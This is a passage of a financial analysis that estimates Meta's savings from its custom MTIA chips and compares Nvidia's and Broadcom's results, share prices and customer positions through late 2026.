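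$200 billion × 60% × 40% = $48 billion

Meta would save that much only if every chip it installed were custom. The bank must have assumed a much smaller proportion:

$8.5 billion ÷ $48 billion = 17.7%

The calculation assumes that the $120 billion for chips is what Meta would pay to buy them all from outside suppliers. If the $120 billion is instead what Meta would pay after the saving, the proportion is 16.5%. The table uses the first assumption and the midpoint of 5.5 gigawatts.

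| Custom chips' share of new capacity | Gigawatts of MTIA | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | $4.8 billion |
| 17.7% | 1.0 | $8.5 billion |
| 50% | 2.8 | $24 billion |
| 100% | 5.5 | $48 billion |

The estimate therefore depends on about one gigawatt of MTIA chips, the size of Meta's first order. If only half of that order arrived in 2027, the saving would be a little over $4 billion, unless earlier deliveries of Iris and Arke made up the difference.

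The prices behind the estimate are harder to check. At $120 billion for 5.5 gigawatts, chips cost about $22 billion per gigawatt, and a 40% discount brings MTIA to about $13 billion, close to what Broadcom seems to earn per gigawatt. But $22 billion is little more than half the $40 billion Nvidia says it earns from a gigawatt of Rubin. Nvidia's figure includes GPUs, networking and other equipment, which explains some of the gap. If Meta would otherwise have bought Rubin systems, the bank's figure may be too low.

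A 40% lower chip price may also reduce the cost of each answer by less than 40%. At 60% of a Rubin GPU's price, an MTIA 450 would only break even with the GPU on many short requests, though Meta would keep most of the discount on long ones. Tan claimed on the September call that custom chips could do the work at half the cost of a GPU, but he was talking about OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, which his company sells.

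A saving of $8.5 billion would be about 6% of $145 billion, the top of Meta's 2026 capital spending forecast. Companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they use it, so the saving would reach Meta's profits gradually. Over five years, it would add about $1.7 billion a year to profit before tax, compared with revenue of $60.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

### Nvidia's share of inference

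The Information reported that Nvidia's share of inference chips rose to 74% in the first quarter of 2026, up eight percentage points from a year earlier. Sceptics had argued in March that Nvidia would lose ground as AI computing shifted to inference. The Motley Fool's *Nvidia Stock Is Struggling in 2026* (2026), which repeated the 74% figure in July, added that Nvidia's inference revenue exceeded the combined AI revenue of rivals such as Broadcom and AMD.

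That is good evidence that Nvidia was not generally weaker in inference than in training, but little can be learned from it about MTIA, because Meta had not yet put Iris into production and the chips meant for chatbots were a year away. It is also hard to reconcile with KinNgai Chan's March estimate of roughly 90%, so the two must measure different things.

The same article cited a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that sales of custom AI processors would grow 45% in 2026 and sales of GPUs only 16%. The GPU figure probably refers to the number of chips sold rather than revenue, because Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October, 110% more than a year earlier. If Nvidia sold 16% more GPUs, its revenue per GPU rose about 80%, partly because newer GPUs cost more and partly because it sells more networking with them. Custom chips can therefore make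 up a growing share of the chips sold without reducing Nvidia's share of revenue.

Nvidia's and Broadcom's accounts offer a more direct comparison, since their quarters end within a week or so of each other.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's total revenue | Broadcom's AI revenue | Nvidia's as a multiple of Broadcom's |
|---|---|---|---|
| January/February 2026 | $68 billion | $8.4 billion | 8.1 |
| July/August 2026 | $96.2 billion | $16.7 billion | 5.8 |
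| October/November 2026 | $115.8 billion | $21.7 billion (forecast) | 5.3 |

Nvidia added far more revenue than Broadcom over those months, but Broadcom grew faster. Nvidia's sales kept rising, as Billy Duberstein had predicted in March. Custom chips also gained ground on Nvidia, as the sceptics had expected, though mainly through Google's TPUs. Broadcom's figure includes networking equipment that data centres use with GPUs, so the table somewhat overstates the shift to custom chips.

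Nvidia's sales by customer type also suggest a gradual shift. Hyperscalers spent $60.1 billion with Nvidia in the October quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Other data-centre customers spent $47.5 billion, 195% more than a year earlier. The reported figures imply that hyperscalers' spending rose by about 71%, while their share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell from about 69% to 56%.

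We would expect this if the companies that can design their own chips were starting to use more of them. But 71% is still fast growth, and some of the hyperscalers' demand may be counted under other customers. Meta, for example, rents capacity from the cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius, which were already receiving Rubin systems. Google's cloud division was receiving them too, even though Google has the most established custom chips in the industry.

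The GPU shortage limits how much any of these results can prove, because other customers will buy whatever Meta doesn't. Nvidia has bet heavily on demand staying strong. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the October quarter. The $390 billion equals more than three years of production costs at that quarter's rate, so Nvidia would lose a lot of money if large customers turned to their own chips sooner than it expects.

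Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the quarter to January, 12% more than in the October quarter. The January quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4%. The forecast assumed no sales of data-centre computing chips to China.

### How profits doubled while the shares fell

In July The Motley Fool wrote that Nvidia's shares had gained 7% since the start of the year, while the main chip index had risen 58%. Sales and profits were growing quickly, so investors must have been paying less for each dollar of profit. A share price can always be split into two parts:

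share price = earnings per share × price-to-earnings multiple

Investors pay a higher multiple of earnings when they expect profits to grow for years, and a lower one when they fear profits are about to peak. In July Nvidia traded at 23 times forecast earnings, compared with 21.5 for the average company in the S&P 500, so investors were paying little extra for its faster growth.

Competition from custom chips and fear of slower AI spending are both possible reasons, but the multiple doesn't show how much each contributes. A memory shortage also explains some of the gap with other chip companies, because it raised the prices that memory makers charge and Nvidia pays.

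The multiple then fell much further. Nvidia earned $1.30 per share in the quarter to October 2025 and $2.70 in the same quarter of 2026. Multiplying each by four gives rough annual earnings of $5.20 and $10.80 per share.

| | Share price | Annualised earnings per share | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | $186 | $5.20 | 36 |
| 20 November 2026 | $126.80 | $10.80 | 12 |

*Nvidia's Worst Losing Streak Since 2008 Now Has an SEC Problem* (South, 2026) gives the November price and the 32% fall since January used to calculate the first price. Earnings doubled and the multiple fell by two thirds, so the price fell by about a third.

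Most of that fall happened within a month, and MTIA is an unlikely cause. Nvidia's shares had already dropped from an October record before Jensen Huang left as chief executive, which EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang’s Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (2026) linked to wider worries about AI valuations. The shares sold off again when he stepped down on 12 November (Betz, *Nvidia shares sell off as CEO Jensen Huang resigns*, 2026). The company's filing gave no reason for the resignation, but Bomey wrote in *Nvidia posts strong earnings amid Jensen Huang exit, reported SEC probe* (2026) that Huang had been ousted.

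On 17 November Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, 6.5% above the $108.7 billion analysts expected, and its shares rose 2% in after-hours trading. They fell 12% on 20 November after Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, was looking into Nvidia's accounting practices. The SEC had not announced any enforcement action. Nvidia had also received a subpoena from California over chip sales to China.

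South put the fall in Nvidia's share price over the month to 20 November at 41%, which implies a price of about $216 before the fall and a loss of roughly $2.2 trillion in market value. That is about four times the $550 billion Nvidia might lose if Meta replaced a gigawatt of Nvidia chips with MTIA every year. South attributed the fall to the reported accounting inquiry, the subpoena and the change of chief executive, not to custom chips. Before the fall, Nvidia's shares were 16% above their closing price on 11 March.

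### Broadcom's September results

Broadcom (2026) reported revenue of $29.6 billion for the quarter to 2 August, up 86% from a year earlier. AI revenue of $16.7 billion beat the company's own forecast of $16.0 billion but fell short of the $17.2 billion analysts had wanted when Broadcom gave that forecast in June.

Broadcom's sales mix in the August quarter supports the case for custom chips better than its March results did. In March, networking was expected to provide most of the near-term growth. In the August quarter, XPUs brought in 73% of AI revenue, or about $12.2 billion, more than twice the $5.6 billion of non-networking AI revenue two quarters earlier. Tan attributed the quarter's accelerator shipments to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and discussed only future chips for Meta.

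Tan forecast AI revenue of about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028, and said Broadcom had secured the supply for both. The 2027 forecast still met the March promise of more than $100 billion because other customers made up for Meta, whose deliveries were now due later than some analysts had assumed. The table shows the capacity Tan described for the three customers whose plans he gave in gigawatts.

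| | 2027 | 2028 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| OpenAI | 1.3 | More than 5 | More than 6.3 |
| Meta | Up to 1 | 2 or more | About 3 |

Meta accounts for about an eighth of this capacity, and less if Broadcom's two unnamed customers and Google are included. In March, Bernstein's Stacy Rasgon attributed two gigawatts to Meta, a fifth of the total Tan gave for 2027. Meta's orders have not shrunk since June, but Anthropic's have grown. In March, Tan had expected Anthropic to use a little over three gigawatts in 2027.

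At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, two gigawatts for Meta in fiscal 2028 would bring Broadcom $20 billion to $30 billion, or 9% to 13% of its forecast AI revenue. Meta would still be a large customer, but the forecast would no longer depend on it.

Broadcom's shares slipped 0.82% in extended trading after the results, according to the investing platform INDmoney (2026). The company's forecast for 2027 was only $3 billion above the $112 billion that Tan had implied in June. The 2028 forecast was new, but some analysts on the call thought the outlook conservative, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Tan said that demand exceeded the outlook and that Broadcom was working to increase supply.

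Broadcom's gross margin fell about two points in a quarter to 75%, as the company had warned, and it forecast 73% for the next quarter because XPUs were making up more of its sales. Its operating margin was still 68%, up from a year earlier, because sales grew much faster than operating costs. By September, investors who had worried in March that custom chips would add revenue but little profit had less reason for concern.

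Google remained the bigger risk to Broadcom. Broadcom's shares had fallen in August on news of a deal between Google and Marvell, another company that helps customers design chips. Tan responded on the September call that a new long-term agreement with Google would bring in tens of billions of dollars a year for several years. He also said Broadcom was shipping its latest TPU ahead of a version that Google had started earlier with MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer. The agreement makes a sudden loss of Google's business unlikely, but it doesn't stop Google from giving new work to Marvell or MediaTek.

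Broadcom shares were at $350.10 on 17 September, down 10.8% in a month, according to Duprey. They closed at $327.08 on 30 November, 4% below their price on 11 March. By the method used for the March price, Broadcom would need about $97 billion of annual AI revenue to justify $327.08, less than the $115 billion Tan had forecast for the fiscal year that had just begun. As with Nvidia, Broadcom's outlook had improved since March, but investors were paying less for it.

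### Meta's other design partners

Other companies besides Broadcom are helping Meta with chips. Liu (2026), in *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google*, cited industry sources in July who expected Qualcomm and Broadcom to remain key partners and also named Arm and MediaTek. The sources thought Meta's purchases of AI chips for its data centres could soon catch up with Google's or Amazon's.

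Arm's work with Meta doesn't threaten Broadcom. Arm and Meta developed a central processor that Meta plans to pair with MTIA, according to The Decoder. An AI server needs a central processor to run general software and manage its accelerators, so Arm's chip takes business from other makers of central processors. Each additional MTIA server could mean more sales for both Arm and Broadcom.

MediaTek could compete directly with Broadcom. Omar Sohail of the technology site Wccftech had earlier cited a DigiTimes report that Meta had asked MediaTek to develop Arke. But Duprey later named Broadcom as the co-developer of both Arke and Astrid, and Tan's figure of three generations by the end of 2027 only makes sense if Broadcom supplies Arke. Meta may have changed partners, or MediaTek may be working on part of the chip or on a different one. Broadcom is the more likely partner for the MTIA 450 and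 500.

Meta has also strengthened its own design team. In 2025 it offered $800 million for the South Korean chip start-up FuriosaAI, which refused, and then bought the Californian start-up Rivos and took on more than 400 of its employees, according to Bloomberg. Tan had dismissed customer-owned tooling partly on the grounds that AI companies have better uses for their engineers, but several hundred of Meta's new employees specialise in chips. Yee Jiun Song, the Meta vice-president in charge of the programme, said his team usually needs two years to take a chip from design to production. The new staff could therefore reduce Meta's need for Broadcom from about 2028, but they can do little to change who supplies Arke or Astrid.

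### Suppliers as possible shareholders in Meta

In October, Meta was raising money through a large share offering in which Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom might take part, according to *NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom May Invest in Meta, Their Own Biggest Customer* (Jadeja, 2026). Meta's capital spending was $34.9 billion in the third quarter. Its free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for equipment, was −$2.1 billion.

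If suppliers invested in Meta, some of the money would come back to them as orders. If Nvidia bought $1 billion of new Meta shares and Meta spent the money on Nvidia systems, Nvidia would earn $750 million in gross profit at a 75% gross margin and still own the shares. But its reported sales would be a less reliable sign of demand, because Nvidia itself had supplied the customer's money. If Meta spent the money on MTIA instead, Nvidia would be helping to pay for chips meant to replace its own, though the shares would compensate it a little if those chips made Meta more profitable.

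Broadcom has more to lose from a customer that runs short of cash, since it can't resell cancelled MTIA chips. It already helps other customers raise money. In June it set up a financing platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, and the platform's first $35 billion paid for a gigawatt of Anthropic's computing. Broadcom may guarantee part of the equipment's resale value. Meta had looked safer than Anthropic or OpenAI because it could pay for its chips out of advertising profits. Its advertising business was still growing by more than 25% a year, but by October it no longer covered all of Meta's spending.
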